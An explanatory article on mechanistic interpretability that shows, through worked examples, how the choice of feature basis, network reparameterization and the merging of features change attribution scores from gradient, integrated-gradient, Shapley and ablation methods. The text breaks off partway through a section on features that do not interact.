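# How the choice of feature basis changes attribution results in interpretability

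## What are attribution scores and feature bases?

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among a set of features. Each feature gets a number, called its *attribution* or credit. For example, a lender can use attribution to see how much an applicant's income raised a credit score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of trained neural networks, use it to see which internal units led a language model to a particular next word. The *feature basis* is the set of features used to describe the input or the model's internal state, and it is chosen before any credit is divided.

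### Dividing an output among features

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attributions for a model that is a function f from a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) to one output. An attribution is a list of n numbers, in which the i-th number is the contribution of xᵢ to the output at x relative to the output at a second list x′, called the *baseline*.

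The baseline is there because blaming a cause for an outcome involves comparing that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline represents the cause's absence. For an image classifier, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black image. For a text model, they suggest replacing the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model, with zeros.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

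C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

Suppose the person puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The model predicts $115,000. With a baseline of no investment, the prediction is zero, so the difference to divide is $115,000. The first investment gets $105,000 and the second gets $10,000.

The model's slopes rank the investments in the opposite order, because an extra dollar returns $10 in the second and only $1.05 in the first. The slopes are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. Attribution describes what the money already invested contributes, so it depends on the amounts as well as the slopes.

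### Four methods

In a linear model like this one, each feature has a fixed effect, so it is easy to divide the output among the features. Neural networks are nonlinear, so a feature's effect usually depends on its own size and on the other features. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to divide a neural network's output, and four of them recur in work on feature bases.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output at the input itself:

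φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

If the baseline is not zero, the change xᵢ − x′ᵢ replaces xᵢ. The method takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network (the calculation that training already uses) gives the slopes for all features at once. But the slope at a single point can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. The slope at x = 2 is therefore zero, so the method gives x, the only feature, no credit for the rise.

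**Integrated gradients (IG)** is their remedy. It averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the feature's change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the same example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the feature's change of 2 gives the feature the full credit of 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

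The **Shapley value** comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff or cost among players. Features play the part of the players:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The formula is easier to understand as an average. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes adding the features one at a time in a random order and averaging, over all orders, the change in output when feature i is added. The simplest version gives absent features their baseline values, but other rules for absent features can lead to very different scores. An exact calculation for n features takes 2ⁿ evaluations of v, so beyond about 20 features analysts usually use sampling or shortcuts for particular kinds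 of model.

**Ablation** removes one feature, leaves everything else in place and measures the change in the output:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

When the feature is part of the input, this is also called occlusion. When it is part of the model's internal state and the replacement value comes from a run on a different input, it is usually called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the internal state at one layer and one word position with the state saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that piece of internal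 state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts.

### The sum rule

In the investment example the two credits added up to the whole difference in output. As a general requirement this is the *sum rule*:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness, also called efficiency or local accuracy, requires attribution scores to sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. A product of two features is enough to show that the four methods do not all satisfy it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores should sum to 1.

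| Method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Sum | Sum rule in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 | only for some models |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ | 1 | exact |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 | exact |
| Ablation | 1 | 1 | 2 | only for some models |

Ablation overshoots because setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so each factor gets credit for the entire output. The rule does hold for ablation if the output is a sum of separate effects, one per feature.

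For the Shapley value the rule follows from the procedure. In any one order, the successive changes start from the output with no features present and finish at the output with all of them, so they add up to the whole difference, and averaging over orders preserves the total. The argument for IG is similar. At each point on the line from baseline to input, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over features, of slope times change. Adding up these rates along the line gives the total difference on one side and the sum of the IG scores on the other. (A numerical approximation of the integral will be off by a small amount.)

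Gradient times input obeys the sum rule for some nonlinear models as well as linear ones. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* for ReLU networks without biases, the constants that each layer adds, although Sarpong and Commey later wrote that the rule holds only when the model is linear. Doubling the input of such a ReLU network doubles its output, and the slopes stay the same along the whole line from zero to the input. IG with a zero baseline averages these slopes, so it equals gradient times input, and both give the exact sum. Most networks have biases, however, so this result doesn't cover them.

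Two attribution methods can both obey the sum rule and still divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. IG gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives ½ to each feature, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and the researchers concede that preferring one set to the other is somewhat subjective.

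The rule also concerns only the full set of features. The credits of a smaller group may not add up to the effect of removing that group, because one number per feature cannot record how features act together. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared, which included gradient times input, IG and ablation, makes the two match for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly.

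These differences disappear on linear models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that any method that obeys the sum rule and two other common requirements reduces to gradient times input when the model is linear. This makes linear models convenient for studying the effect of the feature basis, because the choice among these methods cannot change the scores.

### What can serve as a feature

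The features in the examples so far were input variables, but the same formulas also work inside a network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers at each word, called the *activation*. The later layers compute the output from these activations, so an analyst can replace x with an activation h and divide the output among the parts of h.

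The obvious parts are the individual neurons, each of which supplies one number. But neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because many respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing*, a report from the AI company Anthropic. One proposed reason is *superposition*, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons must spread each concept over many neurons.

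An analyst can instead use directions in activation space. A direction is a pattern across neurons, such as "neuron 5 up and neuron 9 down by the same amount". Any m independent directions describe an m-dimensional activation as completely as the m neurons do. Switching between these descriptions is a *change of basis*, and it doesn't change what the model computes.

If there are more concepts than dimensions, however, m directions are too few to give each concept its own. A *sparse autoencoder (SAE)* is a network that learns a larger set from examples of activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write its two steps as

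z = σ(Uh + b)  (encoder)

ĥ = Dz + c  (decoder)

The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix U, adds constants b and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output is the sparse code z, a long list of numbers. Each position in the list is one *latent*, and only a few latents are active (nonzero) on any given input. The decoder assigns each latent a direction, which is a column of the matrix D, and these directions together form the *dictionary*. To rebuild the activation, the decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's entry in z, sums the results and adds a constant c. The rebuilt activation ĥ is close to h but rarely equal to it, and the difference h − ĥ is the *reconstruction error*. Training reduces the squared error while penalising or capping the number of active latents.

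Some authors, including Ameisen and colleagues, call the learned units features. "Latent" is more cautious because it doesn't imply that a unit of the SAE corresponds to anything the model itself uses. Researchers choose the number of latents before training. Shi and colleagues mention dictionaries of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active. They stress that such figures are not counts of the features in the model.

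If the analyst keeps the reconstruction error as an extra term, the latents and the error add up to exactly the original activation, and latents can receive credit. For a latent, gradient times input is its activation times the slope of the output with respect to that activation. This approximates the effect of ablating the latent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, recommends it only for generating hypotheses, because attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model may shift when someone intervenes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, checked the approximation on four pairs of models and SAEs. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of change in 91–97% of the single-latent ablations that had any effect. In one example, Google's Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability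 of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating one latent raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent's credit for the answer was negative.

Two related tools extend this from single activations to whole computations. A *transcoder* is a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from its input, so researchers can use it in place of the layer. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the features active on one prompt, in which each edge represents the direct effect of one feature on another or on the output.

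Finally, a group of variables, neurons or latents can count as one feature. Image researchers group pixels this way when they cover a square of them with a grey patch and record how the output changes. Ancona and colleagues did this to one photograph with patches of different sizes and got different maps of which pixels mattered. Only the larger patches produced a map centred on the main subject.

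### The choice of features

All four methods start from a finished list of features. So do the theorems behind them. For example, the proof that the Shapley value is the only division that meets certain fairness conditions assumes a given set of players. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices such as the baseline or the treatment of absent features, and they recommend reporting these choices. The analyst chooses the list of features before any of these, and each attribution score is defined relative to the whole list.

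The investment model shows how much can depend on it. Suppose the same person describes the portfolio by the first investment, x₁, and the total invested, T = x₁ + x₂. These two numbers carry the same information as before, and the model becomes

C = 10T − 8.95x₁

The prediction is still $115,000 and the baseline is still no investment. But the total now gets a credit of $1,010,000, and the first investment's credit drops from $105,000 to −$895,000. The two credits add up to $115,000, as the sum rule requires.

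## Why does a feature's credit depend on the other features in the basis?

In the investment model, x₁ got a credit of $105,000 when the analyst listed it with x₂ and −$895,000 when listed with the total. A linear model is simple enough that we can trace such a change to its source.

Suppose the output depends on an activation h through fixed weights g:

f(h) = g · h = g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + … + gₘhₘ

For a linear model, g is also the gradient. To describe h in a new basis, an analyst picks m independent directions b₁, …, bₘ and writes the activation as a weighted sum of them:

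h = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ

The number aᵢ is the *coefficient* of bᵢ, or how much of that direction the activation contains. Putting this sum into the model gives one term per direction, and with a baseline of zero each term is that direction's credit:

φᵢ = (g · bᵢ) aᵢ

The factor g · bᵢ, called the *sensitivity*, is how much the output rises if aᵢ goes up by 1 and the other coefficients stay fixed. The credits always add up to g · h because the weighted sum equals h. Integrated gradients, ablation and the simplest Shapley value all give these scores on a linear model.

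### One direction with three different credits

The model f(h) = 2h₁ + h₂ outputs 8 at the activation h = (3, 2). In the standard basis, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) get credits of 6 and 2.

If we keep (1, 0) but replace the second direction with (1, 1), the activation is one unit of (1, 0) plus two units of (1, 1), so the credits become 2 and 6. With (2, 1) as the second direction, they become −2 and 10.

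| Second direction | Coefficients | Sensitivities | Credit to (1, 0) | Credit to second direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | −1, 2 | 2, 5 | −2 | 10 | 8 |

The sensitivity of (1, 0) is 2 in every row, because g · (1, 0) involves no other direction. Its coefficient changes because (1, 1) and (2, 1) also contribute to h₁. Two units of (1, 1) supply 2 of the 3 units in h₁, which leaves 1 for (1, 0). Two units of (2, 1) supply 4, which is 1 too many, so the coefficient of (1, 0) must be −1.

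Changing the second direction can give the first direction, (1, 0), any credit, positive or negative. If the second direction is (t, 1), the credits are 6 − 4t for (1, 0) and 2 + 4t for (t, 1), so (1, 0) gets zero credit at t = 1.5.

All three credits in the table correctly measure the effect of ablating (1, 0). Ablation subtracts the feature's share of the activation, and that share depends on the basis, so the three ablations are different interventions along the same direction. They leave (0, 2), (2, 2) or (4, 2), and the output becomes 2, 6 or 10, which is a fall of 6, a fall of 2 or a rise of 2.

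Here, changing the feature basis changes the scores even though the baseline and the formula for credit stay the same. Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods by five choices, but the feature basis isn't one of them.

### What determines the coefficient

If the directions form a basis, there is exactly one set of coefficients. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, a paper on signal processing, give the formula. Put the directions into a matrix B as its columns, and the coefficients are

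a = B⁻¹h

Each coefficient is therefore aᵢ = rᵢ · h, where rᵢ is the i-th row of B⁻¹. Because B⁻¹B is the identity matrix, rᵢ · bᵢ = 1 and rᵢ · bⱼ = 0 for every other direction bⱼ, so rᵢ must be perpendicular to all the other feature directions. In the example, the row for (1, 0) is (1, 0) in the standard basis, (1, −1) when the other feature is (1, 1), and (1, −2) when the other feature is (2, 1).

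The coefficient aᵢ depends on the other directions only through the space they span. Rescaling those directions or mixing them with one another doesn't affect aᵢ. Tilting any of them out of that space turns the row rᵢ, which changes aᵢ for most activations.

The dependence disappears if the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The inverse of B is then its transpose, so each row rᵢ is the direction bᵢ, and aᵢ = bᵢ · h. This is the *projection* of h onto bᵢ, and it involves no other feature.

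It is tempting to use projections for every basis, but Chen and colleagues warn against assuming that projections can serve as the coefficients that rebuild a signal. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes what goes wrong. For directions of length 1,

bᵢ · h = aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (bᵢ · bⱼ) aⱼ

so a projection mixes a feature's own coefficient with those of all the features that overlap with it. Even a feature with a coefficient of zero can have a large projection. In the running example, projections onto (1, 0) and (1, 1), with the second scaled to length 1, would give credits of 6 and 7.5. These add up to 13.5 instead of 8, because the overlap between the two directions counts twice.

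Another formula could obey the sum rule and give each direction a score that does not depend on the rest of the basis, but it would be useless because every direction would get the same score, whatever its relation to the model. If (1, 0) keeps its score when (1, 1) replaces (0, 1), then (0, 1) and (1, 1) must have equal scores, because the total stays the same. The same argument applies to any other pair of directions, so each direction would get an equal share of the total, here 4.

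### Keeping a direction or keeping a measurement

The investment example seems to work the other way round. The amount in the first investment stayed at $100,000, but its slope fell from 1.05 to −8.95. The analyst kept a measurement (the number of dollars in the first investment) rather than a direction. An extra dollar in x₁ is new money when x₂ is held fixed, but it has to come out of the second investment when the total is held fixed. The direction that goes with x₁ therefore changed from (1, 0) to (1, −1), whose sensitivity is 1.05 − 10 = −8.95.

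Each feature in a basis has a direction bᵢ and a measuring row rᵢ, and its credit is the sensitivity g · bᵢ times the coefficient rᵢ · h. If an analyst keeps bᵢ fixed, the sensitivity stays the same, but changing the other features can alter rᵢ and therefore the coefficient. If the analyst keeps rᵢ fixed instead, the coefficient stays the same, but the sensitivity can change.

The distinction also matters when researchers intervene on SAE latents, as Guo and colleagues do. Steering adds a fixed multiple of a latent's direction to the activation, so to a first approximation its effect depends only on the sensitivity. Ablation removes the latent's current contribution, so its effect also depends on the coefficient.

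### Sound in time and in frequency

A change of basis can make attributions for trained models much easier to read. A sound recording, for example, is a list of thousands of samples, and a single sample means little to a listener. The Fourier transform is a change of basis that rewrites the recording as a sum of waves of different frequencies, without losing any information.

In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) put two extra layers in front of a trained network. One converts the samples to frequencies and the other converts them back, so the network's output stays the same. They then assign credit with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score backwards through the network and preserves the total at each layer. The credit of sample n has the form xₙcₙ, where cₙ acts as a sensitivity. The credit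 of a frequency is its coefficient times the sum of the cₙ, each weighted by the wave's value at sample n. This is the linear formula above, with c in place of g.

For a network that classifies a speaker's sex from a voice recording, the method spread credit by time fairly evenly over the loud parts, which gave no clue to how the network works. It concentrated credit by frequency between 180 and 200 Hz and at the higher harmonics, a pattern typical of female voices. The total credit was the same in both descriptions.

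In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) extend integrated gradients to any invertible, differentiable transformation of the input. In one test, on a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor, deleting the 3% of frequencies with the most credit changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. A clean pulse signal consists mostly of two waves, so a few frequencies contain far more of it than the same share of time points. The larger change therefore doesn't mean that the frequency scores describe the network more accurately. Kechris and colleagues caution that a badly chosen transformation can produce a clean-looking but misleading map.

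### More directions than dimensions

In a basis, the list of directions settles every credit. In a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, it doesn't. Add (1, 1) to the standard basis, so that the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Many codes now rebuild h = (3, 2) exactly, and all of them have the form

z = (3 − t, 2 − t, t)

for some number t. The sensitivities are 2, 1 and 3, so the credits are 6 − 2t, 2 − t and 3t.

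| t | Code | Credit to (1, 0) | Credit to (0, 1) | Credit to (1, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | (0, −1, 3) | 0 | −1 | 9 | 8 |

Each step down the table adds (−1, −1, 1) to the code. This removes one unit each of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and adds one unit of their sum, (1, 1), so the activation doesn't change. If D is the matrix of directions, the code changes n that leave the activation unchanged are those for which Dn = 0. They form the dictionary's *null space*. Adding such an n to the code changes the credits by amounts that sum to g · (Dn), which is zero, so it can shift credit between directions but can't change the total.

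As *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) notes, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions gives each signal infinitely many representations. The analyst needs a rule for choosing one, and the rule determines which features get the credit.

A natural rule for choosing a code is to use as few directions as possible. Here that produces a tie, because three of the codes in the table use two directions each and none uses only one. Chen and colleagues propose basis pursuit, which picks the code whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. This sum, the L1 norm, is also a common sparsity penalty in SAEs.

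The penalty only makes sense if all directions have the same length. The direction (1, 1) has length √2, so scaling it to length 1 turns its coefficient from t into √2·t. The penalty is then

|3 − t| + |2 − t| + √2·|t|

The penalty equals 5 at t = 0, about 3.83 at t = 2 and about 5.24 at t = 3. Its minimum is at t = 2, so the rule selects the credits 2, 0 and 6. Without the scaling, an analyst could reverse this result by writing the third direction as (0.1, 0.1). Its coefficient would then be 10t, the penalty would be lowest at t = 0, and the credits would be 6, 2 and 0. A direction's length doesn't affect its credit within a given code, since doubling the length doubles the sensitivity and halves the coefficient, but here it changes which code has the lowest penalty.

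Another rule minimises the sum of squared coefficients. With directions of length 1, this gives t = 1.25 and credits of 3.5, 0.75 and 3.75, so every direction gets some credit. Chen and colleagues show the same spreading on a larger scale. The rule uses many waves to represent a signal built from a single wave in their dictionary.

Under a sparsity penalty, adding a direction can also shift credit away from the existing ones. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth direction that points along (3, 2). It can rebuild the activation alone at a penalty of √13, or about 3.61, which is lower than the 3.83 needed without it. The new direction then gets all 8 units of credit and the other three get none.

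The sparse code is unique under some conditions, such as when the dictionary's directions overlap very little, but researchers know little about whether trained SAEs learn dictionaries that make their codes unique (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee a unique SAE either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when activations vary along only one direction, infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct them without error, and the active directions of two such SAEs can be almost perpendicular.

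### Rewriting the network itself

In all these examples, an analyst redescribes the activation of a fixed network. It is also possible to rewrite the network. Suppose the next layer computes y = Wh. Choose any invertible matrix M, replace the activation h with Mh, and replace the weights W with WM⁻¹. The result is

(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

so the output is the same for every input. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this a gauge freedom, a physics term for a choice of description that has no observable effect. There are many such rewritings. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that, leaving aside uniform rescaling, they form a family with d² − 1 dimensions for an activation of d numbers. For d = 1,000, that is 999,999.

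In the running example, the original network's neurons hold (3, 2) and its output weights are (2, 1), so the neurons get credits of 6 and 2. One rewriting of the network computes the same function with neurons that hold (1, 2) and output weights of (2, 3), which changes the credits to 2 and 6. Because both networks produce the same outputs, no test of those outputs could show which division of credit is right.

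The credits do stay the same if the analyst transforms the feature directions along with the network, so that b becomes Mb. The sensitivity is then (gM⁻¹)(Mb) = g · b, and the coefficients don't change either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes the same correction for steering vectors. The credits change only when the analyst uses individual neurons as the features, because the neurons of the rewritten network correspond to different directions in the original.

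*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a three-neuron network in which rotating the basis moves the credit to a different direction. For an input x, the activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the third gets all the credit. The paper then rotates the basis so that one of the new directions lies halfway between the first two neurons. This direction gets all the credit in the rotated basis, although it is perpendicular to the third neuron and combines two neurons that had none.

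*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves the converse for a network's final layer. Under standard technical assumptions, if two models behave identically, an invertible linear map plus a constant shift turns one model's final-layer activations into the other's. Elsewhere in a network, the architecture can restrict the choice of M, for example by applying a nonlinearity to each neuron separately. Attention layers also leave some freedom, but *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, reduces this freedom to rotations and rescalings within pairs of coordinates.

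### Experiments on rewritten networks

Cain tested the effect of such rewritings on trained networks, starting with a small one that recognises handwritten digits. Cain multiplied its hidden activations by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final layer to compensate. All the predictions stayed the same, and the raw outputs changed by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error.

The geometry of the activations changed much more. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two activations, changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change and reports that roughly 28% of neighbours changed. That figure is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neighbours the two lists share divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both. An overlap of 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed, so closer to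 16% were replaced.

A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, gave a similar overlap. The effect grew with the matrix's *condition number*, which is the most it stretches any direction divided by the least. At a condition number of 20, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of images. All cosine similarities stayed the same when the condition number was 1, where the matrix only rotates or reflects the activations.

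These experiments measured similarity between activations and did not assign credit to features. Attribution to individual neurons is more fragile in one respect, because a rotation alone can change it. Rotating the axes in the running example by 45 degrees changes the credits from 6 and 2 to 7.5 and 0.5, even though every angle and distance between activations stays the same.

This also limits Cain's suggested remedy of agreeing on standard coordinates by *whitening* the activations. Whitening rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. In the digits network, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all about 1 afterwards. But whitened activations remain white after any rotation, so whitening can standardise the angles between activations without determining how credit divides among the axes.

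Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, found that rotations alone can change the result of an analysis of real language models. The analysis uses a model's activations to judge whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. To decide how many components of the activations to keep, it compares the activations with copies in which each coordinate's values are shuffled separately. This separate shuffling makes the number kept depend on the choice of axes.

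Karasan rotated the hidden layers of five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and adjusted the weights to keep the outputs the same. In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of texts and the verdict changed for 26%. As a control, Karasan repeated the analysis on four of the models with a new random shuffle but no rotation. None of the 1,200 verdicts changed. Two alternative scores, which use only the lengths of activations and the angles between them, changed by less than 0.0000001 under the rotations. Like Cain's experiments, this one didn't measure attribution.

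## What happens to Shapley credit when features are merged or split?

An analyst can also change a feature list by merging or splitting features. A lender might list an applicant's income and savings separately or treat them as one feature, "finances", that is either present or absent as a whole. The same choice arises when a category such as country of residence enters a model as several yes-or-no columns.

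In a linear model, each variable has a fixed effect, so a merged feature gets the sum of the old credits and the other features keep theirs. In a nonlinear model, the merged feature's Shapley value can be more or less than that sum. Because all the credits must still add up to the same total, any difference changes the combined credit of the features that weren't merged.

### Dividends

In cooperative game theory a set of players, here features, is a *coalition*. The *worth* of a coalition S is v(S), measured here from the model's output with no features present. Smaller coalitions inside S may already account for part of this worth. The *dividend* of S is the part that none of them accounts for:

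D(S) = v(S) − (the sum of D(R) over all smaller coalitions R inside S)

For a single feature, the dividend is the feature's value alone. For two features, it is v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}), which is positive if they produce more together than separately and negative if their effects overlap. For the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the dividend is 1 for the pair and 0 for each feature alone. For max(x₁, x₂) at the same input and baseline, the dividend is 1 for each feature alone and −1 for the pair, because adding the second feature does not increase the output.

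Besner (2021), in *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value*, uses dividends to write the Shapley value in a simple form. The members of each coalition share its dividend equally:

φᵢ = the sum of D(S)/|S| over all coalitions S that contain i

This matches the earlier description using random orders. Suppose only one coalition, with t members, has a nonzero dividend D. As features join in a random order, the output changes by D when the last of those t members arrives. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each gets D/t. Any v is a sum of functions like this, and the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values.

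### The merging formula

Suppose the analyst merges several features, and k of them belong to a coalition of t features with dividend D. Before the merger, those k features receive kD/t between them. Afterwards they count as one member, so the coalition has t − k + 1 members and the merged feature receives D/(t − k + 1). The change follows by arithmetic:

D/(t − k + 1) − kD/t = −D(k − 1)(t − k) / [t(t − k + 1)]

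The change is zero if k = 1, because the coalition has as many members as before, and if k = t, because the merged feature receives the whole dividend. Only coalitions with at least two of the merged features and at least one other feature contribute to the change. In the model ab + c, for example, a and b interact, but merging them does not change their total credit or c's, because c takes no part in the interaction.

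Each outsider's share of the dividend in an affected coalition changes from D/t to D/(t − k + 1). Outsiders therefore gain credit when the dividend is positive and lose it when the dividend is negative, and the reverse holds for the merged feature. When two features are merged, the pair's total credit changes by −D/6 in a coalition of three or four and by −3D/20 in a coalition of five.

### Three models with three features

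Three models each take features a, b and c, which are all 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The first model computes the product abc, which is 1 only when all three features are present. The second computes the maximum, which is 1 when any feature is present, and the third computes the median, which is 1 when at least two are.

| Model | Dividend of each feature alone | Dividend of each pair | Dividend of all three |
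|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | −2 |

In each model, the three features are interchangeable and their Shapley values sum to 1, so each feature gets 1/3. Merging a and b changes these values as follows.

| Model | a and b, listed separately | a and b, merged | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Maximum | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
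| Median | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The order in which features join explains the results for c. In the product, c changes the output only if it joins last. In the maximum it must join first, and in the median it must join second. With three separate features, c has a ⅓ probability of joining in each position. Once a and b join together, c can only join before or after them, with a probability of ½ each. So c gains credit in the product and the maximum, but loses all of it in the median because it can no longer join between a and b.

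The same reasoning applies to a model that outputs 1 when at least q of n features are present. If q is between 2 and n − 1, merging two features raises their joint credit from 2/n to 2/(n − 1). If q is 1 or n, merging lowers it to 1/(n − 1). With ten features, the pair's credit goes from 0.20 to about 0.22 in the first case and about 0.11 in the second.

Whether a and b gain or lose credit when merged depends on how c changes the interaction between them. Knowing whether they need each other or can replace each other is not enough, since they need each other in the product and can replace each other in the maximum, yet the pair loses in both. In the product, a and b have no joint effect until c is present, when their interaction rises from 0 to 1. In the maximum it rises from −1 to 0, because once c is present neither a nor b adds anything. In the median, where the pair gains, it falls from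 1 to −1. The change in interaction equals the dividend of all three features, which is 1 for the product, 1 for the maximum and −2 for the median. *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) gives the general rule that two players who combine their resources gain if the other players reduce the complementarity between them and lose if the others increase it.

### Harsanyi's paradox

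Economists first found this effect in bargaining. In 1977 John Harsanyi pointed out that people who bargain as a single unit can end up with less than if they had bargained separately. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, reports Chae and Heidhues's explanation that the members of the unit give up several "rights to talk" in exchange for one.

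In the dividend formula, a right to talk corresponds to one equal share of a dividend. Merging the pair in the product leaves it with one share out of two instead of two out of three, so it loses credit. The median has a negative dividend, so the pair gains credit by taking a smaller share of it.

Vidal-Puga works through an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which merging two players can raise or lower their joint Shapley value, depending on how much the two are worth together. Each is worth 1 alone, and a third player is worth 2.6875. The third player and either of the others are worth 3.875 together, and all three are worth 5.1875. If the first two are worth 2.5 together, merging raises their joint Shapley value from about 2.44 to 2.5. If they are worth only 2 together, merging lowers it from about 2.27 to 2.25. The dividend of all three players is −0.375 in the first case and 0.125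 in the second, and merging changes the pair's credit by a sixth of that dividend, with the opposite sign.

One proposed remedy is to let the merged player keep its members' rights to talk. Vidal-Puga (2012), the journal version of that paper, analyses a bargaining procedure that leads to a weighted Shapley value, in which a merged player of two members gets twice the weight of a single player. This weighting preserves the pair's credit of 2/3 in the product, and it removes the paradox for convex games, in which a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one. The maximum isn't convex, and there the weighting increases the pair's loss, reducing its credit to 1/3, compared with 1/2 under the ordinary Shapley value. After the merger, the pair and c each have a dividend of 1 alone and share a dividend of −1, and the pair is assigned two-thirds of the −1.

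Haller (1994), in *Collusion Properties of Values*, studies the effect in voting. In a *proxy agreement*, one player acts with the power of both and the other contributes nothing. Under the Shapley value this has the same effect as a merger, because removing a player who contributes nothing doesn't change the other players' scores. Haller shows that a proxy agreement can lower a pair's joint Shapley value when voters have unequal numbers of votes, but not in non-trivial majority games where everyone has one vote. The calculation for q out of n features gives the same answer, where the trivial cases are q = 1 and q = n.

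### Merging features that don't interact

Besner identifies a condition under which merging leaves every outsider's credit unchanged. Two players are *disjointly productive* if the presence of one never affects what the other adds, whichever other players are present:

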